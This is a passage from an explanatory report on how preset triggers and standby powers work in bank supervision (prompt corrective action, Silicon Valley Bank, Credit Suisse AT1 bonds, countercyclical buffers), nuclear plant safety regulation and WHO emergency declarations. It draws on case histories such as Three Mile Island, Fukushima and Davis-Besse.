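Given these figures, Congress might hesitate to attach severe measures to an earlier signal. A bank with a 20 percent chance of failing will probably survive, so closing every bank at that level would produce many false triggers. Milder duties, such as a ban on dividends or an order to raise capital, would be easier to defend because a mistake would do less harm. GAO acknowledged that a threshold that catches most weak banks will also catch healthy ones, and that the right balance depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

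Regulators often had warning before a bank failed. GAO examined 252 banks that failed from 2008 onwards and found that 82.5 percent had been on a regulator's watch list within two years of failing. For the listed banks, the median time between listing and failure was 631 days. Yet among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had faced no other enforcement action, formal or informal, until their last 180 days, and 28 percent had faced none until their last 90 days. Among banks that failed later, those shares fell to about 22 and 8 percent. The Federal Reserve denied that its own enforcement had been inconsistent.

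Better signals would therefore have solved only part of the problem. The signal that required officials to act came late. They also had an earlier signal, but acting on it was discretionary and they were slow to do so. GAO recommended combining early signals with mandatory action by adding indicators that would require a response, as it had in 1991, when it proposed a "tripwire" system linked to specific unsafe practices.

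Earlier attempts to do this had achieved little. In 1991 Congress told regulators to set safety standards for matters other than capital, including numerical standards for earnings and asset quality. In 1994 it gave them wide flexibility over how to use this power, and they rarely used it. Regulators also tried in the 1990s to add a measure of excessive concentration in one type of lending to the capital rules, but gave up because they could not find a reliable one.

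In GAO's survey, 23 of 29 experts wanted to change the rule, and their most popular options were adding a measure of risk to the capital thresholds, raising the thresholds and adding another trigger. The FDIC agreed to consider changes but warned that triggers unrelated to capital carried a greater risk of unintended consequences. *Fixing prompt corrective action* (Kupiec, 2016) later proposed tracking how well a bank could cover its bad loans, a figure that depositors could also follow. Regulators have since raised some of the ratios and added one for the highest-quality capital, but the five categories still depend on capital.

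### The case for a late deadline

Regulators defended the rule because it limited delay, whether or not it reduced losses. The capital thresholds still applied if a bank contested regulators' other orders. State regulators often came under heavy pressure to leave a failing bank open, and the federal rule gave them the authority to close it and a procedure to follow. Because of the 90-day deadline, the FDIC also knew when a sale was probably coming, so potential buyers had time to inspect the bank's loans. FDIC officials believed this produced higher bids.

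They also argued that banks hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds. GAO's comparison could not measure this benefit because both groups included only failed banks, which left out any bank that raised capital early to avoid the process and survived. The comparison also could not show how long regulators would have kept weak banks open without a deadline.

The joint review by the banking agencies' inspectors general, Federal Reserve OIG (2011), concluded that regulators had applied the rule appropriately, and attributed the disappointing results to the rule's reliance on capital and the speed of the downturn. The two reviews largely agree about the mechanism. They support the conclusion that a mandatory deadline can stop officials from waiting indefinitely after the threshold is crossed, but does not reduce the time they lose before then.

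### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, never reached the threshold. The bank served technology companies and their investors, and its deposits tripled from the end of 2019 to the end of 2021. It put much of the money into long-term government-backed bonds. These carry little risk of default, so they receive little weight in a risk-weighted capital ratio, but their market value drops when interest rates rise, as they did steeply in 2022.

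Accounting rules let a bank keep a bond on its books at roughly what it paid if it intends to hold the bond until it matures. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had about $15 billion of unrealised losses on such bonds and about $16 billion of equity. The bank's total risk-weighted capital ratio was still about 16 percent, far above the 10 percent threshold for a well-capitalised bank. The losses would lower the ratio only if the bank had to sell the bonds, which would happen only if depositors withdrew their money.

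On 8 March 2023, the parent announced that it had sold about $21 billion of other securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Most of the bank's deposits were above the insurance limit, which gave customers a strong reason to run. They withdrew $42 billion on 9 March, and the bank expected them to ask for about $100 billion more on 10 March. California's regulator closed the bank that morning and appointed the FDIC as receiver. The FDIC first estimated that the failure would cost about $20 billion.

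This was a clearer case of a missed trigger than most of those in 2008. Prompt corrective action played no part, because the bank was well capitalised by its last accounts and insolvent in practice two days after an announcement. Three regulators had told GAO in 2011 that banks with sudden shortages of cash often failed before their capital fell far enough to trigger action, and withdrawals by phone and computer have since made such runs much faster. A ratio reported quarterly is too slow to trigger action in time, even if it reflects losses accurately.

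The bond losses, however, were in the published accounts months before the run. Supervisors also knew about many of the bank's weaknesses. The Federal Reserve's own review, published in April 2023, found that they had not fully appreciated how serious the problems were and had let the bank take too long to fix the ones they identified. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, and supervisors had still not finished an informal enforcement agreement they had begun preparing in 2022. GAO had described much the same pattern in 1991.

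### Bonds that absorb losses: Credit Suisse

A bank can also arrange in advance for its creditors to bear losses. Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which spread after the 2008 crisis, pay interest like ordinary bonds, but their contracts state conditions under which they turn into shares or lose their value. If those conditions are met, the bank owes less and so has more capital, without having to find new investors in a crisis.

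Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, had issued the kind of bond that loses its value, and the contracts contained two triggers for that loss. One was a core capital ratio of 7 percent for most of the bonds. The other was a "viability event", which covered a rescue in which the state gave the bank extraordinary support that improved its capital.

Credit Suisse never came close to the numerical trigger, reporting a core capital ratio of 14.1 percent at the end of 2022. On 15 March 2023, while customers were withdrawing money, the financial regulator FINMA and the Swiss National Bank announced that the bank still met the capital and liquidity rules, as Moneycab's *Bundesgericht bestätigt Streichung von Boni für frühere CS-Kader* recounts. By the end of the month, Credit Suisse had drawn CHF 168 billion in emergency liquidity, all of which it later repaid. As at Silicon Valley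 Bank, the problem was a loss of confidence, which the capital ratio did not measure.

The write-down came by official order instead. On 19 March the Swiss authorities announced that UBS would take over Credit Suisse, its smaller rival. The same day, Switzerland's government, the Federal Council, amended a three-day-old emergency ordinance to authorise FINMA to order a write-down. FINMA did so immediately, making bonds with a face value of about CHF 16.5 billion worthless. Shareholders received compensation in the takeover, although they normally lose their money before bondholders do.

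About 3,000 investors challenged the order in some 360 cases, and Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court revoked it in a partial decision of 1 October 2025. The court gives its reasons in *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025). According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), FINMA had argued that the order was a political act of state security that no court could review, but the judges rejected that argument.

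The judges held that no viability event had occurred, because Credit Suisse had enough capital on the day and the state's measures provided liquidity without directly affecting its equity. They also held that taking property on this scale required a clear statutory power, and that the banking and supervision laws FINMA cited were too vague or dealt with other matters. The article added on 19 March could not supply that power because it violated several constitutional rules, including the limits on emergency ordinances and the guarantee of ownership.

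FINMA and UBS appealed to the Federal Supreme Court. Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds* explains that this court has suspended the effect of the ruling, so the bonds remain worthless. The lower court, the Federal Administrative Court, has not decided whether investors should get their bonds back. Its *Suspension of AT1 cases* (2025) put the other cases on hold until the appeal ends. The appeal was still pending in late October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026).

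Tribunals abroad have been less receptive to the investors' side. SRF's *US-Berufungsgericht lehnt AT1-Klage gegen die Schweiz ab* reported that an American appeals court dismissed a claim for about $370 million in July 2026 because Switzerland had acted as a regulator and so had immunity, though arbitration under investment treaties continues. AWP's *UBS gewinnt laut Bloomberg US-Rechtsstreit um Boni für CS-Manager* reported that American arbitrators rejected the argument that FINMA had acted without a legal basis, in a case that two former Credit Suisse bankers brought over bonuses linked to the bonds.

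In a second case from the same rescue, the Swiss finance ministry cancelled or cut the bonuses of Credit Suisse's top three levels of management. The Federal Supreme Court upheld the cuts in a ruling published in October 2026. Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses* quotes the judges on the public interest in preventing excessive pay at a bank that needed so much state aid. The ministry's power came from an article of the Banking Act that parliament had passed years earlier as part of its too-big-to-fail rules. State aid triggered the power, and the court held that the government had a duty to act once the aid was granted.

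The two orders differed in many ways, and the Supreme Court may yet uphold both. But the bonus cuts rested on a standby power whose condition and consequence were already in the statute, while the government wrote an important part of the legal basis for the bond order on the day FINMA used it. The authorities have started to address this. JURIST's *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful* (2025) describes new rules, published on 1 October 2025, that define FINMA's powers in viability events and rank AT1 bondholders ahead of shareholders.

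### The countercyclical buffer

Prompt corrective action and AT1 bonds respond to trouble at a single bank, while the countercyclical buffer is meant to prepare a whole country's banks before trouble comes. The Basel Committee, where central banks and regulators agree on international standards for banks, introduced the buffer in 2010. While credit is growing unusually fast, the national authority requires banks to hold extra capital, normally up to 2.5 percent of their risk-weighted assets. In a crisis, the authority removes the requirement so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. A bank that falls short of its buffer can stay open but faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

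The signal is the credit-to-GDP gap. Statisticians divide the total debt of households and non-financial companies by national output and subtract the ratio's long-run trend. If *g* is the gap in percentage points, the Basel guide sets the buffer as follows:

- zero if *g* is below 2
- 2.5 × (*g* − 2) ÷ 8 percent if *g* is between 2 and 10
- 2.5 percent if *g* is above 10

Suppose that private debt equals 156 percent of GDP and the trend is 150 percent. The gap is 6 points, halfway between the two thresholds, so the guide gives 2.5 × 4 ÷ 8, or 1.25 percent. A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another $1.25 billion of capital.

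The formula guides the authority without binding it. One good reason for this is that the ratio of debt to GDP can rise because output has fallen. Suppose a country's debt is 152 percent of GDP and the trend is 150 percent, so the formula gives a buffer of zero. If a recession cuts GDP by 5 percent while debt stays the same, the ratio rises to 160 percent. With the trend roughly unchanged, the gap reaches 10 points and the formula gives the full 2.5 percent, just when banks most need relief.

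A long credit boom also pulls the trend upward, so the gap can be deeply negative for years after a crash, even if lending has started to grow dangerously again. The Basel Committee therefore told authorities to treat the guide as a common starting point, look at other evidence such as property prices, and explain their decisions. Buffer increases normally take effect 12 months after they are announced, to give banks time to raise capital, so an authority that waits until the danger is obvious will be about a year too late. Cuts apply at once.

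Relatively few countries had a buffer when the pandemic arrived in March 2020. Sweden and Norway required 2.5 percent, Hong Kong and Iceland 2 percent, the Czech Republic 1.75 percent and Slovakia 1.5 percent. The United Kingdom, Denmark, Ireland and Lithuania required 1 percent, and France 0.25 percent. Germany and Belgium had announced buffers that were not yet in force. Many of these countries cut the requirement to zero within weeks, while Norway and Hong Kong cut it to 1 percent.

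The United States had no buffer to release. Under a framework it adopted in 2016, the Federal Reserve would raise the buffer once risks to the financial system were meaningfully above normal, but it never found that they were. In March 2019 its board voted to keep the rate at zero, with Governor Lael Brainard dissenting. Following the Basel guide would also have kept the rate at zero, because American households had reduced their debts after 2008 and the gap was still negative. Officials also pointed out that annual stress tests already required large American banks to hold substantial capital. These arguments were reasonable, but acting on them left the country without this tool when a shock came from outside the financial system.

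It is hard to say how much the releases helped elsewhere. Economists at the European Central Bank found that in 2020, banks whose capital was close to the level at which dividend limits begin lent less to companies than banks with more room. This supports the idea behind releases, which lower that level for every bank at once. It also suggests that banks are reluctant to use buffers that remain in force, even though the rules allow it. A 2022 Basel Committee evaluation found some signs that releases had supported lending, but the evidence was not strong. Most of the buffers were small, and the effect of a release is hard to isolate because governments were guaranteeing business loans, central banks were providing cheap funding and regulators were restricting dividends at the same time.

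Since 2020, a growing number of authorities have set a positive buffer in normal times instead of waiting for a credit boom. They can release this buffer, often called a positive neutral rate, in any severe shock. The Bank of England had already raised its neutral rate from 1 to 2 percent in December 2019. The Netherlands and Sweden have also chosen 2 percent, Ireland 1.5 percent and Australia 1 percent. The Basel Committee has endorsed the practice as an option for its members.

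After the change, officials no longer have to recognise a dangerous boom a year or more before it ends, which was the hardest judgement, but they must still decide when to release the buffer and when to rebuild it. The drawback is that banks must hold the extra capital even in years when nothing is wrong. The buffer is also useful only if officials are willing to release it in a crisis, because otherwise it acts as a higher minimum requirement.

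## Nuclear plants: automatic shutdown, graded alarms and regulatory escalation

An American nuclear power plant operates under four standby mechanisms. The fastest shuts down the reactor within seconds, and the slowest tightens supervision over months or years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, sets the rules for all four.

| Mechanism | Signal | Decider | Consequence | Speed |
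|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic trip | Instrument readings, such as coolant pressure | Nobody | The reactor shuts down | Seconds |
| Licence time limits | Safety equipment out of service | Licensed operators at the plant | Repair the fault or shut down | Hours or days |
| Emergency classes | Plant conditions on a written list | The senior person in charge at the plant | Emergency staff mobilise and the authorities are told | 15 minutes to declare, 15 more to notify |
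| Reactor Oversight Process | Inspection findings and performance figures | The NRC | More inspections, and eventually a shutdown order | Months or years |

### Automatic trips

A reactor trip, or scram, inserts control rods that absorb neutrons and stop the nuclear chain reaction. Instruments constantly measure reactor power, coolant pressure, coolant flow and other quantities, each with its own trip value. At many plants, four separate channels measure each quantity, and the reactor trips when any two pass its trip value. A single broken instrument therefore cannot cause a trip or prevent one.

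In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common American type, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. A trip cuts the current, and the rods fall in within a few seconds. They also fall if the magnets lose power accidentally, so a power failure causes an unnecessary shutdown instead of a missed one. Engineers choose trip values that give the rods enough time to act before the reactor reaches a damaging temperature or pressure.

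Even this mechanism failed at the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey on 25 February 1983. Instruments signaled a trip, but both breakers that should have cut the current failed to open. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later. The breakers had also failed three days earlier, but staff missed it because an operator had tripped the reactor manually at almost the same moment.

A reactor can still overheat after a successful trip because radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6 or 7 percent of the reactor's full power and still about 1 percent a few hours later. In a reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is roughly 200 megawatts falling to 30. The pumps that remove this heat need power and water. The reactors whose fuel melted at Three Mile Island and Fukushima had all tripped correctly.

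### Time limits in the licence

Every plant's licence includes technical specifications, which list the equipment that must work while the reactor runs and how long the plant may operate without it. A plant normally has at least two grid connections and two diesel generators in case the grid fails. Under the NRC's standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors, operators have 72 hours to repair one failed diesel generator, but only two hours to restore one if both are out. If they miss the deadline, they must shut down the reactor within six hours and cool it fully within 36.

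Suppose one generator fails at noon on Monday. The operators have until noon on Thursday to repair it. Otherwise the reactor must be off by 6 p.m. that day and cold by midnight on Friday. Shutdown is the default, so nobody has to prove that the plant has become unsafe. As with the deadline for closing a failing bank, anyone who wants more time has to justify it. The NRC can agree not to enforce a limit in a particular case, and some licences let the owner extend certain limits to as much as 30 days if a risk calculation supports it.

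The weak point is detection, because the clock generally starts when staff discover a fault, which may be long after it arose. Regular tests shorten that delay for pumps and generators, but a crack where nobody inspects can grow for years without starting the clock.

### The four emergency classes

When a plant's condition deteriorates, the staff compare it with a list of emergency action levels. These are conditions, written in advance, that each correspond to one of four classes. NRC's *Emergency Classification* explains that the classes group events by their effects and by the response they require, on and off the site. Arizona Emergency Information Network's *Emergency Action Level* describes the classes in plain terms:

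- An unusual event poses no threat to the public, but staff at the plant and outside agencies should pay closer attention.
- An alert is also a low-level event, and people staff the emergency centres as a precaution.
- A site area emergency involves the actual or likely failure of functions needed to control the event.
- A general emergency threatens public safety, and some protective action, such as evacuation, is likely.

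Plant staff have 15 minutes to declare an emergency once operators have indications that an action level has been exceeded. They then have 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities. The person in charge, initially the shift manager, makes the declaration without asking the company's headquarters or the NRC for permission. In a general emergency, plant staff recommend how to protect the public, but state or local officials decide whether to order an evacuation.

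Most plants base their action levels on a template by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body. The template's levels build on each other, as the example of a power loss shows. The plant in this example has two diesel generators and can keep the reactor cool for four hours on batteries and steam-driven pumps.

| Time | Event | Class declared |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 a.m. | A storm cuts every grid connection. The reactor trips and both generators start | None |
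| 2:15 a.m. | The grid has been unavailable for 15 minutes | Unusual event |
| 3:00 a.m. | One generator fails | No change |
| 3:15 a.m. | The plant has depended on a single power source for 15 minutes | Alert |
| 4:00 a.m. | The second generator fails | No change |
| 4:15 a.m. | The plant has had no source of alternating current for 15 minutes | Site area emergency |
| 5:30 a.m. | Staff conclude that power is unlikely to return by 8:00 a.m. | General emergency |

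The 15-minute waits filter out brief interruptions. Staff are expected to assess the situation during each wait, so they should declare the emergency as soon as the 15 minutes are up. State and county officials would hear about the unusual event by 2:30 a.m. and the general emergency by 5:45 a.m.

Each step in the example comes before the harm it is meant to limit, unlike a fall in a bank's capital ratio. The plant declares a general emergency two and a half hours before its cooling is due to run out, when the fuel is probably still intact. The last step requires judgement, since somebody has to decide that power is unlikely to return. Every class also has a catch-all level that lets the person in charge declare an emergency if a serious situation doesn't match anything on the list.

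Operators declare the lower emergency classes fairly often. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #47* counted 29 unusual events and three alerts in 2013, and nothing more serious. Declaring an unusual event unnecessarily does little harm, so operators have less reason to hesitate than they would if the only alarm always meant evacuation.

### The Reactor Oversight Process

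The NRC also judges how well each plant is run. Since April 2000, its Reactor Oversight Process has combined inspectors' findings with performance figures that owners submit every quarter. The NRC rates the safety significance of each result as green (very low), white (low), yellow (moderate) or red (high). One figure counts unplanned trips, so shutdowns, the fastest mechanism, inform regulatory escalation, the slowest. More than three trips in 7,000 hours of operation lead to a white rating, more than six to yellow and more than 25 to red.

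These ratings place a plant in one of five columns of a table called the Action Matrix. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), the manual that inspectors follow, sets out the current version.

| Column | What puts a plant there | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only green ratings, or white findings that the owner identified itself | Standard inspections |
| 2 | Any other white rating | An inspection of the owner's analysis of the problem |
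| 3 | One yellow rating | A broader inspection, with the NRC's own check of how far the problem extends |
| 4 | Two or more yellow ratings, or one red | A wide-ranging inspection, an outside review of safety culture, a meeting with the commissioners and written commitments |
| 5 | No reasonable assurance that the owner can or will protect the public | A shutdown order |

The ratings determine which of the lower columns a plant is placed in. A regional office that wants to depart from the prescribed response needs approval from the agency's top staff official, who must inform the commissioners. Placement in Column 5 depends on judgement. The manual gives examples, such as repeated serious violations, but sets no numerical threshold at which the NRC must act. American banking law, by contrast, sets a capital ratio for closure. In Column 4, the NRC must issue a letter recording the owner's commitments,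 and it may also order a shutdown or take other measures.

A plant whose performance figure returns to green stays in the worse column until inspectors are satisfied that it has dealt with the cause. To leave Column 4, it must also complete the actions listed in the NRC's letter, and the agency may keep extra oversight in place for up to two years afterwards. These rules prevent a plant from escaping scrutiny through one good quarter, but they can also keep a poor performer under scrutiny for a long time, which critics regard as a sign that the process does not work. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011) complained that nearly 20 percent of operating reactors had spent at least 40 percent of the previous decade in the NRC's "penalty box".

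The ratings also arrive late. In one of the manual's examples, inspectors identify a serious problem in March and the NRC settles on a yellow rating near the end of June. The plant then moves to Column 4, effective 1 January, because another yellow finding was still open early that year. Backdating corrects the record, but the extra inspections can begin only after the NRC decides. The delay was longer at a real plant, Browns Ferry 1 in Alabama, which the NRC placed in Column 4 because of a red finding. The finding dated from the last quarter of 2010, but the NRC did not issue it until May 2011.

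### Three Mile Island, 1979

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically after eight seconds. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. A light in the control room indicated that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators thought this meant it had closed. Another instrument suggested that the system contained too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling that had started automatically.

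The operators closed a backup valve at 6:22 a.m., but the fuel was already badly damaged. Radiation alarms led the shift supervisor to declare a site emergency shortly before 7 a.m., almost three hours after the accident began. The station manager declared a general emergency at 7:24. The state's emergency agency received a call at 7:02, but the NRC's regional office did not learn of the accident until about 7:45, because its answering service could not reach the duty officer, who was on his way to work. About half the core melted, although little radiation escaped.

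The supervisor had acted on a lagging signal, since radiation rose only after the fuel had been damaged. The plant's emergency plan also defined its highest class broadly, as an incident with the potential for serious radiological consequences for the public. More precise levels would have helped somewhat, but the operators did not realise that water was escaping, so they might also have missed a level defined by a leak.

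The NRC began a formal review of emergency planning in June 1979 and issued new rules the following year. The rules set up planning zones around each plant, required owners to submit detailed emergency procedures and required the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to review state and local plans. The four emergency classes and the 15-minute limit for notifying the authorities date from the same reforms. The limit for declaring an emergency became a regulation only in 2011. The NRC also put permanent inspectors at every plant and installed direct telephone lines. It also created a separate enforcement office, according to *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* (Nilsen, 2026).

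### Fukushima, 2011

Japan passed a nuclear emergency law in 1999 after an accident at a fuel-processing plant in Tokaimura killed two workers. The law defined conditions that plant operators had to report. Once the responsible minister reported that the more serious conditions existed, the prime minister had to declare an emergency immediately.

When an earthquake struck at 2:46 p.m. on 11 March 2011, the three reactors running at the Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down automatically, and diesel generators replaced the lost grid power. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded most of the generators and electrical equipment. The plant's owner, TEPCO, reported at 3:42 p.m. that the plant had lost alternating-current power. At 4:45 p.m. it reported that it could not confirm that water was reaching the cores of Units 1 and 2, which was one of the conditions for declaring an emergency.

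The government declared the emergency at 7:03 p.m., 2 hours and 18 minutes after that report. The industry minister, Banri Kaieda, had gone to Prime Minister Naoto Kan for approval at about 5:40 p.m. Kan asked about the legal basis and the state of the reactors, then left to meet other party leaders before approving the declaration. TEPCO later estimated that fuel damage in Unit 1 began about four hours after the earthquake, shortly before the declaration. Fukushima prefecture, on its own authority, ordered the first evacuation at 8:50 p.m., for people within two kilometres of the plant. The national government extended the order to three kilometres at 9:23 p.m.

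The law set a written condition and required immediate action, but the decision belonged to someone far from the plant with many other responsibilities. Kan had led a national drill in October 2010 that simulated a loss of cooling at another plant, but he later told parliament that he could not remember the details. American shift managers regularly practise classifying emergencies and can declare one themselves. However, elected or appointed officials hold the power to order an evacuation in the United States too, so part of the Japanese delay could recur there.

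Fukushima also showed that an accident can disable the instruments that action levels depend on, a problem that faster officials could not have corrected. The flood cut power to many of the control room's instruments. On the evening of 11 March, a restored gauge indicated water above the fuel in Unit 1, although the fuel was probably already uncovered.

### Davis-Besse, 2001–2002

In early 2001, inspectors found cracks in tubes that pass through the steel lid of a reactor vessel at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. If such a tube breaks off, cooling water escapes and the reactor may lose a control rod. In August the NRC asked similar plants about their inspections and wanted the most susceptible ones to check their tubes by 31 December.

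FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the spring of 2002. NRC staff doubted that this was safe and in November 2001 drafted an order to close the plant by the end of the year. The NRC never issued the order and, after negotiations, accepted a shutdown on 16 February 2002, just under seven weeks after its original deadline.

In March, workers found a hole the size of a pineapple in the vessel's lid. Boric acid in the leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick, which was not designed for the purpose, still held back the coolant. The plant stayed closed for two years.

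The NRC's Inspector General reported in December 2002 that the agency had accepted the later date largely to reduce the financial cost to FirstEnergy. According to the report, the NRC had informally come to require "absolute proof of a safety problem" before closing a plant, when a lack of reasonable assurance should have been enough. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, disputed these conclusions. In May 2004, GAO reported that the NRC had no specific guidance for deciding whether to close a plant, and had therefore used guidance meant for changes to a plant's licence. GAO also found that the NRC had not always followed that guidance or recorded how it applied it. The NRC's estimate of the risk was too low, and even that estimate exceeded the level the agency generally accepted.

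The other mechanisms had also failed to detect the problem. The licence prohibited any leak through the vessel itself, but nobody had identified one, so no time limit started. Total leakage from unknown sources stayed well below the permitted gallon a minute. The Reactor Oversight Process rated the plant green. There had been warning signs, but none of these thresholds covered them. Boric acid and rust had clogged air filters in the reactor building so badly that staff replaced them every other day or so instead of monthly, and photographs from 2000 showed rust-coloured deposits on the lid.

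Davis-Besse resembles the slow supervision of failing banks more than it resembles Three Mile Island. Officials had a reason and the legal power to act, but no written condition made shutdown the default. The owner could therefore ask them to prove that an expensive closure was justified.

### Written levels and drills

Action levels let people settle what counts as an emergency before one happens. Owners must agree on the levels with state and local authorities, and the NRC must approve the scheme. Engineers can dispute whether 15 minutes without power is serious enough, and county officials can ask what a declaration will require of them. During an event, the shift manager only has to compare the plant's condition with the list. NEI also expects any two plants that use the template to classify a similar event in the same way.

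Drills show whether people can use the emergency levels under pressure. Every plant must hold a full exercise with state and local agencies at least every two years, evaluated by the NRC and FEMA, and smaller drills in between. Plants also record how often their staff classify events, notify authorities and recommend protective measures correctly and on time. A success rate below 90 percent over two years produces a white rating, and one below 70 percent a yellow rating. Poor results can therefore lead to extra inspections before a plant has a real emergency. Findings about preparedness can also lead to extra inspections. The NRC placed the Seabrook reactor in New Hampshire in Column 2 because of a white finding from 2012.

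This approach relies on conditions that other fields may lack. Reactor designers can calculate how long a core will stay covered with water without pumps, and check parts of that calculation in experiments. The thresholds also draw on decades of operation at plants with similar designs. Licensed operators are on site day and night, know the equipment and have the authority to shut it down. Where engineers can't predict how a failure will develop, a precise action level may still be set at the wrong point.

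Davis-Besse also shows that a plant can decay while every indicator remains green, because thresholds cover only what someone chose to measure. Drills do little to help, because each scenario starts from a failure that someone has already imagined. Inspectors with time to look around can notice problems that no indicator covers, although at Davis-Besse they failed to follow up on the signs.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

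The NRC is now reducing its inspections. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required it to look for more efficient forms of oversight, and President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 directed it to revise the Reactor Oversight Process and reduce unnecessary burdens. The commissioners approved the first changes to the Action Matrix on 26 January 2026, in NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). Several white ratings together no longer move a plant into Column 3. White findings that the plant's owner identifies no longer count towards its column, though inspectors still follow them up.

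Both changes have a reasonable purpose. An owner who is penalised for reporting a fault may stop looking for faults, and a series of minor problems may not amount to one serious problem. But the accumulation of white ratings was also one of the few ways that gradual decline could trigger a stronger response under the table. A plant with white ratings in several areas now stays in Column 2, however many it has. When voting on the changes, one commissioner supported the new treatment of self-identified findings but wrote that the cumulative effects "must be well understood", according to an NRC record.

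A second decision, on 25 March, revised the standard inspections that every plant receives. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* puts the total reduction in inspection hours at 38 percent, including measures from 2025 and changes to security inspections that were still only proposed. Each plant keeps its two resident inspectors. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains that inspections of drills, action levels and the upkeep of emergency plans will take place every two years instead of annually. A new version of the main engineering inspection will take place every three years. Inspectors will also document fewer findings of very low significance.

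The NRC argues that plants have become safer since 2000 and that inspections of well-established programmes, including emergency preparedness, produce few findings. Its spokesman told Nilsen that safety performance had steadily improved since 2018. An NRC employee interviewed for the same article did not expect the cuts to cause a major accident, but said that inspectors had found significant problems that plants had missed. Few findings may mean that the plants are well run or that inspectors are looking in the wrong places. Davis-Besse had good ratings until workers found the hole.

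In NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the memorandum recording the March decision, the commissioners told staff to review the engineering inspections after 24 months and assess the combined effect of all the regulatory changes. Staff may restore inspections if they observe a significant decline in safety. This is a standby power, but it has no threshold for a "significant decline", and the inspections that might reveal one will be less frequent. Staff can now make further changes of this kind by informing the commissioners, without waiting for a vote.

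The rules behind the other mechanisms may also change. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page revision of its reactor regulations, including those on emergency preparedness, and its chairman hoped to put a final version before the commissioners around the end of the year (Power Magazine, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). A September proposal would make control-room staff licensing more flexible and revise reporting rules for events that fall short of an emergency (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). In a letter of 18 September published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lawmakers questioned whether the NRC had adequately assessed the combined effect of its reforms on safety and gave it 15 days to explain its reasons for each major change.

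## Pandemics: emergencies declared by officials

The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, can declare an outbreak a "public health emergency of international concern" (PHEIC). He has only three general criteria to apply, whereas nuclear plant staff check the state of a reactor against a detailed written list before they declare an emergency. He also depends on the affected country for much of the evidence, and the declaration gives him little power over the governments that have to respond.

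### How WHO declares an emergency

The procedure comes from the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states. Clift recounts in *Coronavirus* (2020) that negotiations to revise an older version had made little progress since 1995, until the respiratory disease SARS spread across several continents in 2002 and 2003. Governments agreed on the new regulations in 2005.

The process starts in the country where the outbreak occurs. Its health authorities ask four questions:

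- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a substantial risk of international spread?
- Is there a substantial risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to at least two is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours. The questions flag far more events than turn out to matter. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* applied them to 175 events involving emerging infections. Of these, 124 met the test for notification, but a panel of experts considered only 46 of the 175 to be of international concern. At least 78 of the notifications would therefore have been unnecessary. A false alarm does little harm at this stage, since a notification only prompts WHO to look into the event.

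The Director-General then decides whether the event meets all three legal criteria for an emergency:

1. It is extraordinary.
2. It poses a public health risk to other states through the international spread of disease.
3. It potentially requires a coordinated international response.

He must consult the affected country and seek the views of an Emergency Committee, a group of outside experts he convenes for that outbreak. The committee only advises him.

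For 17 years, Directors-General always convened the committee before declaring an emergency. *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* describes the first case. On 25 April 2009, the committee met and the Director-General declared a new strain of influenza an emergency. The regulations do not always require that order. If the affected country agrees that there is an emergency, Article 12 directs the Director-General to ask the committee what measures to recommend. The committee must consider the declaration itself if the two still disagree after 48 hours. In May 2026, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus became the first Director-General to declare an emergency before convening a committee, according to his remarks published by WHO (2026).

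### What a declaration changes

After a declaration, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations. For the Ebola epidemic of 2026, WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) advised affected countries to monitor the contacts of patients for 21 days and to screen travellers as they left. It advised other countries not to suspend flights or refuse entry to people arriving from the affected area.

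The regulations define these recommendations as non-binding advice, but states must share information with WHO. A state that goes beyond the advice and significantly disrupts travel or trade must explain its reasons to WHO. WHO can ask the state to reconsider, but there is no penalty for refusing.

The declaration therefore matters mostly because it attracts attention and money. In *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (2020), Jee, a member of that committee, wrote that one purpose was to alert countries with weak health systems and give WHO a framework for helping them. Other organisations tie their plans to the declaration. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which promotes a goal of having tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days, started counting the 100 days when WHO declared the 2026 emergency (IPPS, *Day Zero*,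 2026).

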